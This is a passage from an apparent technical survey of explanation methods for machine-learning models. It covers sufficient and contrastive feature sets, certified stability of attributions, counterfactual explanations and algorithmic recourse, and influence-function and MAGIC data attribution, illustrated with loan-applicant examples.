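Finding a contrastive set is an NP problem, meaning that a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, since it only has to evaluate one changed input. Checking a sufficient set for a neural network is much harder because the computer must rule out every possible exception, which puts the search in the higher class Σ₂ᵖ. Checking a probabilistic set is harder still because it requires counting the exceptions, and the search is then in NP^PP.

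For trees and neural networks with d features, it is also NP-hard to find a probabilistic sufficient set guaranteed to be within a factor d^(1−α) of the smallest size, for any α > 0. With 100 features and α = 0.1, that factor is about 63, so such a guarantee would be nearly worthless. For a decision tree, it is NP-hard to find even a minimal probabilistic set, meaning one from which no features can be removed without missing the threshold. The deletion procedure fails because it can stop at a set where no single feature can be removed but several could be removed together.

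All of these are worst-case results, and they don't rule out fast answers for a particular model.

Bassan and colleagues bring the strict and probabilistic versions, for single inputs and for whole models, into one framework, where each task is a search for a small set S whose value v(S) reaches a threshold. Their main finding is that the problem becomes easier when v(S) is an average over all inputs instead of the probability for a single input. In the loan example, adding C to {A} lowers the precision for the original applicant from 3/4 to 1/2 but raises the average precision over all eight possible applicants from 9/16 to 7/8. This average never falls when features are added, so the deletion procedure always ends at a minimal set.

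If the population is a fixed dataset, the procedure takes polynomial time for any model that makes predictions quickly, including neural networks. For a single input, the same task is NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles. Bassan and colleagues also prove that a greedy algorithm approximates the smallest global sets within a constant factor for a fixed dataset if the features are independent. For local sets, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a bounded approximation unless P = NP.

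This is an advance, but a global set describes the average case, and the applicant asked about their own loan. Using a fixed dataset can also make the guarantee trivial. If no two people in the data have the same income, income alone is a perfect global sufficient set, because each person matches only themselves on income.

Koriche and colleagues extend probabilistic sufficient sets to explanations that give features a strength and a sign. They convert each feature to +1 or −1 and look for a linear function with at most k non-zero weights that equals f(x) at x. In their example, an applicant gets an interest rate of 8%. The low debt ratio contributes −3 percentage points and the short credit history contributes +11. A set containing the two features could not show the size or sign of these contributions.

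Their measure of quality, the relevance error, is the average squared difference (suitably scaled) between f(x) and the model's output at random inputs to which the linear function gives the same value as x. Minimizing this error is NP^PP-hard for neural networks, so they minimize the ordinary fitting error instead and prove that

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fitting error,

where a larger σ keeps the random inputs closer to x. With k = 5 and uniform inputs (σ = 0), the factor is 32. With σ = 3, each feature differs from the applicant's about 5% of the time, and the factor is only 1.28. So the bound is useful mainly for local explanations.

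In the experiments, an exact solver found the best function for the sampled data within seconds on small and medium problems. On the largest problems, it could not prove that its answer was the best. A faster approximate algorithm worked at every scale. Both had lower relevance error than LIME, though LIME wasn't designed to minimize it.

These methods query the model as a black box, so the model's size has little effect on the solver. Strict guarantees, however, require a complete logical description of the model, which Yu and colleagues name as one of the main obstacles to handling larger models. Their own examples are boosted trees, some trained on images. Huang and Marques-Silva computed all the minimal sufficient sets for decision diagrams with at most 248 nodes. For image classifiers with tens of millions of parameters, researchers have settled for guarantees about a narrower range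 of inputs.

### Certified stability

The top-ranked features from an attribution method, such as the highest quarter of the patches in an image, can be used as a set. To test whether the set is enough, one can blank out the other features and check whether the classifier gives the same answer. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph for which LIME's patches were enough for the classification "loggerhead sea turtle", but revealing three more patches changed it to "coral reef".

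A set of features is stable with radius r if revealing any r or fewer additional features leaves the classification unchanged. This is weaker than sufficiency, which requires the classification to stay the same for every possible value of the additional features, not just when each is blank or has its actual value.

Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, obtain such guarantees by changing the classifier. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of the input, keeps each feature with probability λ in each copy, blanks out the others and averages the resulting class probabilities. The proof is short:

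1. Revealing one more feature makes no difference to the copies that blank it out anyway, so it affects only a share λ of them.
2. Each class probability therefore changes by at most λ, and revealing r features changes it by at most λr.
3. The leading class can lose λr while the runner-up gains λr, so the classification is safe as long as

r ≤ (leading probability − runner-up probability) / (2λ).

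Suppose the two probabilities on the selected patches are 0.75 and 0.15. With λ = 1/8, the guaranteed radius is 0.6/0.25 = 2.4, so revealing any two more patches won't change the prediction. With λ = 1/2, the radius is 0.6, which is less than one patch, so there is no guarantee. Even if the probabilities were 1 and 0, the radius would be only 1/(2λ). With λ = 1/8, that is four patches, out of the 64 into which Xue and colleagues divided each image.

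The theorem doesn't require the features to be blanked out independently, so Xue and colleagues choose 64 masks that give the exact average, and the guarantee holds with certainty. Independent masks would require all 2⁶⁴ combinations. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, so a user who wants it has to use that classifier for predictions too.

Lowering λ reduced accuracy in experiments by Xue and colleagues, most sharply for ResNet50, a convolutional image classifier. Vision Transformer and the language model RoBERTa lost less accuracy when features were missing. Xue and colleagues describe the loss as small, but Jin and colleagues, including Xue, later wrote that strong smoothing degrades accuracy significantly. The certificates are also conservative. When Xue and colleagues searched for additions that would change the classification, it often stayed the same until about half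 the image was involved, although the search could have missed additions that would change it.

Jin and colleagues leave the classifier alone and ask for less. Their *stability rate* is the probability that a random addition of up to r features leaves the classification unchanged. To estimate it, sample N additions and count how many do. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ if

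N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = δ = 0.1, 150 samples are enough, whatever the size of the model or the image. The predictions come from the original classifier, so no accuracy is lost. In an example on DebugML, the research group's blog, LIME and SHAP highlighted similar parts of a picture but had stability rates of 0.37 and 0.76 at radius 2. In the image experiments, LIME and SHAP generally had higher rates than gradient-based methods, but the differences between methods were less clear on text.

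Jin and colleagues also offer a certificate for what they call hard stability, which is issued if every sampled addition preserves the classification. It takes only 22 samples with the same ε and δ. The name is misleading, since the certificate still allows up to 10% of additions to change the classification. With 49 of an image's 196 patches selected, there are 10,879 ways to reveal two or fewer of the others (radius 2), so more than a thousand of these additions could change the classification. Someone who needs certainty at this radius could test all 10,879. At radius 10 there are about 10¹⁵, so sampling is the only practical option.

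Jin and colleagues found that mild smoothing, which keeps each feature with a probability of at least 1/2, still generally raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy. They prove that smoothing improves a lower bound on the rate, but the rate itself may not rise.

None of these certificates shows that the selected features are a good explanation. Xue and colleagues note that selecting the whole image is perfectly stable. The results also depend on how one blanks out a feature, and a photograph with most of its patches missing is unlike the classifier's usual inputs.

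### Realistic inputs and the strength of a feature

Yu and colleagues point out that a solver testing for strict sufficiency checks every combination of feature values, including those that never occur, which makes the sets longer than they need to be in practice. Suppose nobody with a high income has debts. Then {A} is enough to fix the decision for every real applicant, but the solver returns {A, B} because it also checks high-income applicants with debts.

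Restricting the check to realistic inputs still leaves a problem, because a feature can then count as sufficient even if the model doesn't use it. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and everyone in the applicant's district has a high income. The district is then a sufficient set by itself. Choosing between all inputs and only realistic ones is the same choice as between interventional and conditional Shapley values, and the right option again depends on what the user wants to know.

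Sufficient sets also don't show how strongly a feature affects the prediction. For numerical features, a set such as {income, debts} guarantees the decision only for people with exactly the applicant's income and debts, and it doesn't show how much either could change. Suppose the credit score is x1·x2², where x1 is income and x2 is the repayment record, with a cut-off of 0.5. For an applicant at (1, 1), the only minimal sufficient set contains both features, and each feature alone is a minimal contrastive set. These sets treat the two features identically, even though income could fall by half before the lender refused the loan and the repayment record by only 29%.

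## Counterfactual explanations: what change would alter the decision

A counterfactual explanation, a nearby input x′ that gets a different decision, supplies the amounts that a sufficient set leaves out. To find one, Wachter and colleagues choose a target output y′, such as the lender's cut-off, and solve

min over x′, max over λ: λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises moving far from x. In practice, the method searches for the best x′ at a fixed λ, then raises λ and repeats until f(x′) is close enough to y′. Any optimiser that can train a network can do this search. The search can get stuck in a local minimum, so it is run from several random starting points and the best result is kept.

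For the applicant at (1, 1) with the credit score x1·x2², the smallest one-feature change that loses the loan is a fall of 0.29 in the repayment record, to about 0.71. Income would have to fall by 0.5. If both features can change and d is straight-line distance, the nearest refusal is 0.27 away, at about (0.89, 0.75).

### The nearest input and the one a search finds

The refusal 0.27 away is a strong counterfactual in the sense of Günther and colleagues, so the lender would approve every closer input. For example, both features could fall by 0.19 and the lender would still approve. A local search provides only a weak counterfactual, without this guarantee.

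A counterfactual found by gradient search can look identical to the nearest one. Moving from (1, 1) straight down the gradient reaches the cut-off at about (0.88, 0.76), which is almost exactly as far away as the true nearest point. But the search doesn't prove that no closer point exists. Here the formula is simple enough for us to check, but a large network might have a small region of refusals much closer to the applicant.

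For random forests and other tree ensembles, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026), in *Counterfactual Maps*, find the nearest counterfactual exactly. Such a model divides the input space into boxes and gives the same decision throughout each one, so the task is to find the nearest box with the desired decision:

1. List the boxes once, and group neighbouring boxes inside larger ones.
2. For a given applicant, explore the closest group first and record the nearest suitable box found so far.
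3. Skip any group whose enclosing box is farther away than that, since nothing inside it can be closer.
4. When no closer group remains, move the applicant to the nearest point of the best box.

After the initial listing, queries on forests of 100 trees, each five levels deep, took between a few milliseconds and a few tens of milliseconds. The listing is the slow step because the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the depth of the ensemble.

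### The choice of distance

"Nearest" also depends on how the lender measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xk − x′k| / MADk,

where MADk is the median absolute deviation of feature k, a measure of how much that feature varies between people. This distance tends to favour changes to only a few features, which are easier to explain.

Suppose the deviation is 0.2 for both features of the credit score. The applicant would then lose the loan through a change in repayment record at a scaled distance of 0.29/0.2, or about 1.5, or through a change in income at a scaled distance of 2.5. If incomes vary twice as much, with a deviation of 0.4, the distance through income drops to 1.25 and income becomes the nearest change, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

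The choice of distance can change the explanation substantially on real data. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. For each student, they looked for the closest inputs that would give an average prediction. For a white student with a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, ordinary squared distance gave a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. Adjusting the distance for how much each feature varies gave 3.0 and 34 instead. For another student, the unadjusted distance gave a grade average of −1.6.

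Photographs are harder still, because the smallest change that flips an image classifier's decision is usually invisible to people. Researchers who study such "adversarial" changes run essentially the same search. The altered picture is close to the original but isn't one a camera would produce.

### Similar applicants, opposite advice

Earlier sections treated stability as desirable because similar people should presumably get similar explanations. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that stability can conflict with giving useful advice.

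They represent an explanation as an arrow φ(x) with one component per feature. A counterfactual gives the arrow x′ − x. Let δ be the farthest a person can move. The explanation is *recourse sensitive* if, whenever some input within that reach gives the person what they want, the arrow points towards such an input. Its length can be anything above zero. The theorem says that for every δ > 0 there is a continuous model f for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous. (Continuity is weaker than the stability defined earlier, so stability fails too.)

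For a swimmer just west of the centre of a round pond, the shortest way to the shore is west, and for a swimmer just east of the centre, it is east. These directions are opposite however close together the swimmers are. At the centre, every direction is equally good.

A single feature is enough for a proof. Suppose a lender offers one loan to people with few credit accounts and another to people with many, and refuses anyone whose scaled number of accounts is strictly between 0.4 and 0.6. Applicants can change this value by up to 0.15.

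1. Those below 0.45 can only reach approval by moving down, so their arrows must be negative.
2. Those above 0.55 can only reach it by moving up, so their arrows must be positive.
3. A continuous arrow that changes from negative to positive must be zero somewhere between 0.45 and 0.55.
4. But everyone there can reach approval, so a zero arrow fails them.

The conflict depends on how far people can move. If they could move by 0.2, the lender could tell everyone to open more accounts. If they could move by only 0.05, nobody near the middle could move far enough to change the decision, so a zero arrow would be harmless there.

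It also disappears if the set of approved inputs is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two approved inputs stays in the set. Each refused person then has a single nearest approval, which shifts smoothly as their features change. Linear models satisfy this condition, and so does the credit score x1·x2² for non-negative features. But the refused inputs don't form a convex set, so an approved person's nearest refusal can still jump. Someone at about (3, 3.4) is equally close to losing approval through income and through the repayment record, and a tiny change in their features can determine which counterfactual is nearest.

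Fokkema and colleagues also suggest avoiding the conflict by reporting a set of workable directions instead of one. If a single answer is necessary, they would give up continuity before recourse. That seems right for an individual applicant, who loses nothing if a similar applicant gets different advice that also works. The theorem is a bigger problem for methods whose directions are always continuous. SmoothGrad, for instance, returns zero for f(x) = x² at x = 0, although moving in either direction raises the output.

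### From a changed form to an action

A counterfactual describes a different application, which the applicant can submit only after acting to change their circumstances. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of someone with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. The lender approves if salary plus five times the balance reaches $225,000. If only one number changes, the person needs a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000.

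But suppose people save 30% of their salary, so that

balance = 0.3·salary + U,

where U covers everything else that affects the balance. The effect of a raise takes three steps to work out:

1. Use the person's current figures to find U, which is 25,000 − 22,500 = $2,500.
2. Set the salary to its new value, say $85,000.
3. Recompute the balance with the same U, which gives 25,500 + 2,500 = $28,000.

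The total is now 85,000 + 5·28,000 = $225,000, so a raise of $10,000 is enough. The raise in the counterfactual was $25,000 because it held the balance fixed.

Advice based on a counterfactual can also fail because changing one feature may change others. For example, a model might predict a better yield if a rice paddy were at a higher altitude, but moving it uphill also exposes it to colder air, so the prediction may not improve. Karimi and colleagues prove that making only the changes listed in a counterfactual will in general produce that counterfactual if and only if the changed features don't affect any others. They therefore search for the action that takes the least effort, accounting for its side effects. This never takes more effort than a feasible action copied from the counterfactual. For 50 people in a German credit dataset, the copied actions took on average 39% more effort with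 logistic regression and 65% more with a decision tree. One 32-year-old man's counterfactual required him to wait six years, while the easier action was to wait one year and borrow $800 less.

All this relies on knowing the causal equations. In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) show that if an action affects other features, no amount of data can in general guarantee that it will work unless the true equations are known. They construct two causal models that give the same predictions for all observations and experiments, but different predictions for what would have happened to a particular person. They propose instead choosing an action that works with high probability, given either an assumption about the form of the equations or the average effect on similar people. Such an action may still fail, so a lender who recommends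 one should describe success as likely rather than guaranteed.

### After the lender retrains the model

People need time to act on a counterfactual explanation, and the lender may replace the model in the meantime. The nearest counterfactual is especially fragile because it lies at the cut-off, where a slight change in the model can reverse the decision. Robust methods look for a point some distance past the cut-off.

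For a linear score, the required margin is easy to calculate. Suppose the score is 0.6·income + 0.4·savings, with a cut-off of 0.5. Someone who raises both features to 0.5 just qualifies. If each weight could fall by up to 0.05, the score could fall by 0.05·(income + savings), so both features would have to reach 0.56. If the two weights could change by only 0.05 in total, the worst case would be a 0.05 drop in the weight of the larger feature, and raising both features to 0.53 would be enough.

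*Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change* (Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari, 2025) applies the second idea to models such as logistic regression. With d features, the worst case raises or lowers one of d weights, so the method solves 2d simpler problems and keeps the best answer. The paper states the result for a family of limits on the change in the weights, but the argument works only for a limit on the total change. If the limit is on straight-line distance and two features are equal, spreading the change over both weights lowers the score 1.41 times as much as changing one. "Optimal" here means the best trade-off between the applicant's effort and a penalty for low scores, so the worst-case model may still refuse the person. For nonlinear models, the method starts from a linear approximation and loses its guarantee.

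Other guarantees cover small changes to a neural network's weights, or give a probability that a counterfactual stays valid after the model changes. In *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, for example, Duell and Fan (2026) look for counterfactuals that the model classifies with high confidence and little uncertainty.

Real model updates may not resemble the changes that a guarantee covers. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) tested six robust methods and two ordinary ones against eight kinds of update, using small networks on four tabular datasets. Small random changes to the weights altered 0.95% of the networks' predictions, while retraining on a random resample of the data altered 4.9%. On a breast cancer dataset, counterfactuals from APΔS, a method that certifies against small weight changes, stayed valid 94% of the time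 under such changes, but 11% of the time when the network was retrained on the same data from a new random start. Ordinary counterfactuals of Wachter and colleagues' kind stayed valid half the time after the same retraining.

Some methods did much better. Counterfactuals from RNCE, which also certifies against small weight changes, stayed valid at least 95% of the time for every kind of update, although Kostrzewa and Zięba point out that the certificate doesn't explain this. RobX moves the counterfactual towards a training example where the current model's output is stable, and its counterfactuals stayed valid at least 99.4% of the time. Its stricter setting also required the largest changes of any method. On home-equity loan data, these changes were 43% larger than with the milder setting, with practically no gain in robustness.

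Margins don't help much if conditions keep changing in one direction. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) shows that both standard and robust recommendations can fail under such trends, and uses historical data to forecast the trends. A lender could also promise to honour the original terms for a year, which would not require a mathematical guarantee.

### One change that suffices

For a fixed model, a correct counterfactual establishes that one particular change is enough to alter the decision, but a larger change in the same direction may not be. In the earlier example of a score that peaks at a moderate number of credit accounts (model B), a lender with a score cut-off of 0.8 approves applicants whose feature value is between 0.45 and 0.7. An applicant at 0.3 learns that 0.45 would be enough, opens too many accounts, reaches 0.75 and is refused again. To rule this out, the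 applicant needs to know that the score never falls as the feature rises, or the lender has to supply a region in which approval holds.

A counterfactual also doesn't give the reason for the original decision. It shows one contrastive set with new values, and there may be many others. In the law school experiment, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, even though the same network had scored them. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant.

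### Getting accepted without becoming qualified

The lender wants to know whether people will repay, but an applicant can change the prediction without becoming more likely to repay. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* gives the example of a university that counts the books in applicants' homes. Buying 1,000 books would improve an applicant's chance of admission, but it wouldn't improve their academic ability unless they read the books.

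If many people follow such advice, it can stop working. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes an employer whose model has learned that good programmers are active on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Rejected applicants use a tool that fakes daily activity, the employer retrains the model on their data, and activity no longer helps applicants. A master's degree would probably still help because it teaches people something.

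They compare ordinary counterfactuals, causal recourse and improvement-focused recourse, which recommends the easiest action that makes the person likely to be qualified. In a test based on college grades, retraining on data from people who had followed the advice cut the acceptance rate for such people by nearly 80% under the first two methods and left it unchanged under the third. The researchers had deliberately made a symptom of ability easier to change than a cause, so the 80% is not an estimate of how often this happens. The experiment does show that including causal side effects, as Karimi and colleagues do, isn't enough to prevent such a drop if the method still aims only to change the prediction.

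Even advice to change a real cause can stop working once applicants follow it and the model is retrained. In another example from König and colleagues, 55% of people with both a degree and GitHub activity are qualified. The rejected applicants are less self-reliant on average, and only 18% of them would be qualified after getting a degree. If they make up a fifth of the new training data, only 43% of people with both features are qualified, and a retrained model with a 50% threshold rejects everyone with both. König and colleagues prove that improvement-focused advice avoids this problem under certain assumptions, for example if the unobserved influences on a person are redrawn before they reapply.

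Improvement-focused advice requires even more causal knowledge than ordinary recourse, because whoever gives it must know what makes people repay. It can also be harder to follow, and an applicant who needs only one loan this month may reasonably prefer an easier route to approval.

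## Influence functions and other links to training examples

The explanations so far take the trained model as given. An applicant can also ask which past loans led the lender's model to refuse them. Leave-one-out retraining measures each loan's effect directly by training the model again without that loan. With 100,000 past loans, that means training 100,000 models. Influence functions use the lender's existing model to estimate how removing each loan would change the applicant's score.

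### The influence formula

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, derive the formula by gradually taking weight away from one example. Suppose training finds the parameters θ that minimise J(θ), the average loss over N examples, and let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z. The response function is

r(ε) = the θ that minimises J(θ) − ε·L(z, θ).

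At ε = 0 this is the trained model θ*, and at ε = 1/N it is the model retrained without z. The influence function follows the tangent from the first to the second:

1. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so ∇J(r(ε)) = ε·∇L(z, r(ε)).
2. Differentiating both sides at ε = 0 gives H·r′(0) = ∇L(z, θ*). Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J at θ*, which measures how sharply the loss curves.
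3. Solving for r′(0) and moving a distance of 1/N along the tangent gives

change in parameters ≈ (1/N)·H⁻¹·∇L(z, θ*).

Multiplying this by the gradient of the applicant's score with respect to the parameters gives the estimated change in the score. The derivation assumes that J is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction and so has only one minimum.

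The simplest example is a model that makes the same prediction for everyone. Suppose the training data are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the loss is half the squared distance from the prediction. The best prediction is the mean, 4. Without the 10 it would be 2.5, so removing the 10 changes the prediction by −1.5. In the formula, the curvature is 1 and the gradient of the loss on the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the influence estimate is −6/5 = −1.2. The estimate is smaller in size than the true change because it follows the tangent at ε = 0, and the response function, (4 − 10ε)/(1 − ε), curves below that tangent.

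A Newton step corrects this by using the curvature of the remaining examples. If we sum the losses instead of averaging them, the curvature is 5 with all the data and 4 without the 10. The influence estimate divides −6 by 5, while the Newton step divides it by 4 and gives −1.5. This is the exact change, because one Newton step reaches the minimum of a quadratic loss.

### Guarantees for convex models

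Most losses aren't quadratic, so the Newton step is usually only an approximation. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, study how large the errors are when someone removes k of the n training examples from a model with d parameters. The two estimates are

influence function: θ* + H⁻¹·Σ gi,

Newton step: θ* + H_T⁻¹·Σ gi,

where the sums run over the removed examples, gi is the gradient of the loss on example i, H is the curvature of the total loss and H_T is the curvature of the total loss on the remaining examples.

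Earlier proofs assumed that the loss is strongly convex everywhere, but the curvature of ordinary logistic regression shrinks exponentially as the coefficients grow. A penalty on large coefficients restores some curvature, but penalties are usually small in practice, and the earlier error bounds grow with the inverse cube of the penalty. Rubinstein and Hopkins calculate that with a typical penalty, these bounds get worse in proportion to n, the number of training examples.

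Their theorem requires strong convexity only near the point where the Newton step ends. Suppose there is one parameter, the slope of the loss on the remaining training examples is at most 0.01 at that point, and the curvature is at least 0.5 everywhere within a distance of 0.1. Moving 0.02 away in either direction adds at least 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 to the slope in that direction, so the loss is rising beyond that distance and must have a minimum within it. If the loss is convex, this minimum is the retrained model. The theorem's other main condition is that the curvature changes little along the Newton step, which keeps the slope at the end of the step small.

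For logistic regression with independent Gaussian features, Rubinstein and Hopkins work out how the errors grow, assuming that k and d are much smaller than √n. Their upper and lower bounds match, up to constants and logarithms:

| | Average over random sets of k examples | Worst set of k examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error of the Newton step | kd/n² | (k² + kd)/n² |
| Gap between the Newton step and the influence estimate | (k^1.5·d^0.5 + k^0.5·d^1.5)/n² | (k² + k^0.5·d^1.5)/n² |

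With a million examples and 100 parameters, removing one random example gives a Newton error of about 10⁻¹⁰ and a gap of about 10⁻⁹, ignoring constants and logarithms, so the influence estimate is about ten times less accurate than the Newton step. For random sets, the gap divided by the Newton error is √(d/k) + √(k/d), so the Newton step has the smallest advantage when k and d are about equal. For the worst set, when k is much larger than d, the gap and the Newton error are both about k²/n², so the theorem doesn't show that the Newton step is better.

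The Newton step takes more computation than the influence function because it needs a new inverse Hessian for every set of removed examples, while the influence function uses the same one each time. A faster alternative is to add up the Newton steps for removing each example individually and multiply the total by n/(n − k). For the mean of 1,000 numbers with 100 removed, the influence estimate is 10% too small, the sum of single Newton steps is 9.9% too small, and the rescaled sum is only 0.1% too large. Rubinstein and Hopkins also tested logistic regression on features that a language model had extracted from movie reviews, which are less artificial than Gaussian features. The Newton step and the rescaled sum were again much more accurate than the influence function and the unscaled sum, especially for larger removals.

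### Five reasons for the gap in neural networks

The formula is undefined for many neural networks because the Hessian has no inverse. Suppose a prediction is the sum of two parameters. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the prediction, so the loss is flat in that direction. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes damping as the usual remedy. Damping replaces H with H + λI, which has the same effect as penalising any movement away from the trained parameters. It also changes the estimate. In the example of the mean, λ = 1 halves it from −1.2 to −0.6.

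Bae and colleagues divide the difference between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- *Warm-start gap.* Training from scratch and continuing from the trained parameters can lead to different minima, and the formula describes the second.
- *Proximity gap.* Damping keeps the parameters close to their trained values, while real retraining has no such restriction.
- *Non-convergence gap.* People usually stop training before it reaches a minimum, so training for longer would change the model even if nobody removed anything.
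- *Linearisation error.* The tangent misses the bend in the response function.
- *Solver error.* Inverting a large Hessian is impractical, so software approximates the result.

Bae and colleagues measured each part on models ranging from logistic regression to a small transformer, removing one random training example at a time. All five parts were small for logistic regression. For the neural networks, the first three accounted for most of the difference. They call these three "gaps" because they are differences between questions, while only the last two parts are errors in answering a question.

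The question that influence estimates do answer is what they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). If θs is the trained model, converged or not, the PBRF is the θ that minimises

(1/N)·Σ D(f(θ, xi), f(θs, xi)) − (1/N)·L(z, θ) + (λ/2)·‖θ − θs‖².

The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training data. For squared error, D is the squared distance between the new and old predictions, up to a constant. The second term removes the incentive to fit z, and the third is the damping. So the PBRF describes how the trained model would change if z were removed and the model's predictions and parameters otherwise had to stay close to their current values.

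Suppose the model that predicts the mean starts training at 0 and stops early, at 2. Retraining it to convergence without the largest number, 10, gives 2.5. The prediction is 0.5 higher because finishing the training raises it by 2, while removing the 10 lowers it by 1.5. The PBRF without damping ends at 0, a change of −2, and the influence estimate is (2 − 10)/5 = −1.6. These effects differ in size, but in each case removing the 10 lowers the prediction.

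Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates of the change in test loss with three kinds of retraining, using networks trained on a tenth of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The correlations (Pearson) for three of the networks were:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained model | PBRF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
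| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The ranking of examples didn't always match the PBRF so well. For LeNet, another image classifier, the rank correlation was only 0.52.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the effect of removing a training example, and that they are still good enough for tasks like finding mislabelled examples. That is a fair defence for a developer, who can check any example the method picks out. It doesn't help the applicant, who asked what the lender's model would have done without a certain past loan, because influence estimates for these networks provide almost no information about that.

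Kreer and colleagues avoid inverting the Hessian. They sample many sets of parameters near the trained ones, favouring those with low loss, and use the covariance between the loss on a training example and the output of interest to estimate the effect of removing that example. In the example of the mean, the estimate is again −1.2. In general, the method's leading term is the classical formula whenever that formula is defined. But the results depend on how far the samples may go from the trained parameters, and Kreer and colleagues say there is no rigorous way yet to choose this distance.

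### Differentiating through training

Training a network twice on the same data usually gives two different models, because the initial weights and the order of the examples are random. Let f(w) be the output after training on a dataset w, and let f̂(w) be a prediction of that output. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the expected squared error of the prediction into two parts:

E[(f̂(w) − f(w))²] = (f̂(w) − E[f(w)])² + Var[f(w)].

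No attribution method can reduce the variance that comes from random choices in training, because that variance doesn't depend on the method's prediction. At best, a method can predict the average model. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore hold every random choice fixed, which makes the variance zero, and ask how one particular model would have differed if its training data had been different.

Their method, MAGIC, gives each training example a weight, where 1 means normal training and 0 means removal. It then computes the exact derivative of the final output with respect to every weight, through all the steps of training. It works backwards from the end:

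1. Compute how the output depends on the final parameters.
2. At the last training step, record how much each example in that step affected the output.
3. Work out how the output depends on the parameters before that step.
4. Repeat for each earlier step, and add up each example's effects.

The calculation can be illustrated with the mean, if each of the five numbers moves the estimate towards itself by a tenth of the distance between them at every step. Starting from 0, the estimate is 2 after the first step and 3 after the second. The 10 moves it by 1.0 in the first step and 0.8 in the second. The second step also halves the effect of the first, because the five numbers together move the estimate half of the way to their mean. The derivative for the 10 is therefore 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, and the method predicts that removing it would change the result by −1.3. Running the same two steps without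 the 10 gives 1.0 and then 1.6, an actual change of −1.4. The prediction is slightly off because the four remaining numbers move the estimate only 40% of the way to their mean at each step.

Researchers test such predictions by retraining the model without each of many random subsets of the training data. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs is called the linear datamodeling score (LDS). When Ilyas and Engstrom removed 1% of the training data, MAGIC scored 0.96 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for a fine-tuned language model, Gemma-2B. The best earlier method scored 0.25 for the image classifier, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing for Gemma-2B. The comparison somewhat favours MAGIC because one of the earlier methods, TRAK, is designed to predict the average over training runs rather than the result of one particular run.

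MAGIC requires training to be smooth, meaning that slightly changing an example's weight only slightly changes the derivative. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, so researchers may have to modify them. Ilyas and Engstrom found that it can be enough to start the calculation after a few hundred training steps, but then MAGIC cannot measure the effect of data used before that. Accuracy also falls as the share of removed data grows, because the derivative is exact only for tiny changes in the examples' weights. Each output to be explained requires its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 photograph this took 15 minutes on one processor, so 10,000 photographs would take more than 100 days.

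In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed by using each backward pass to calculate the influences on a weighted sum of many outputs. From 50 well-chosen sums, they estimated the influences on 500 photographs with an accuracy score of 0.34. Using the 50 passes on individual photographs and estimating the rest from those results gave 0.22. Exact calculation for all 500 took ten times as many passes and gave 0.91.

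### Tests of MAGIC in 2026

MAGIC seems to work best on fine-tuned language models. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 92 million parameters on children's stories and measured scores above 0.99, whether they removed 1% or 5% of the data. On CIFAR-10, the score was 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times with some of the data missing. MAGIC scored 0.98. SOURCE, which divides training into a few segments and treats the curvature as constant within each, scored 0.39. Two approximations to influence functions, EK-FAC and TrackStar, scored 0.26 and 0.18.

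High scores for random subsets don't guarantee that the examples MAGIC ranks highest matter most. Quirke and colleagues tested this more directly on a 7-billion-parameter language model they had fine-tuned on biology text. Retraining without the 10% of tokens that MAGIC ranked as most helpful raised the loss on biosecurity questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when a random 10% was removed.

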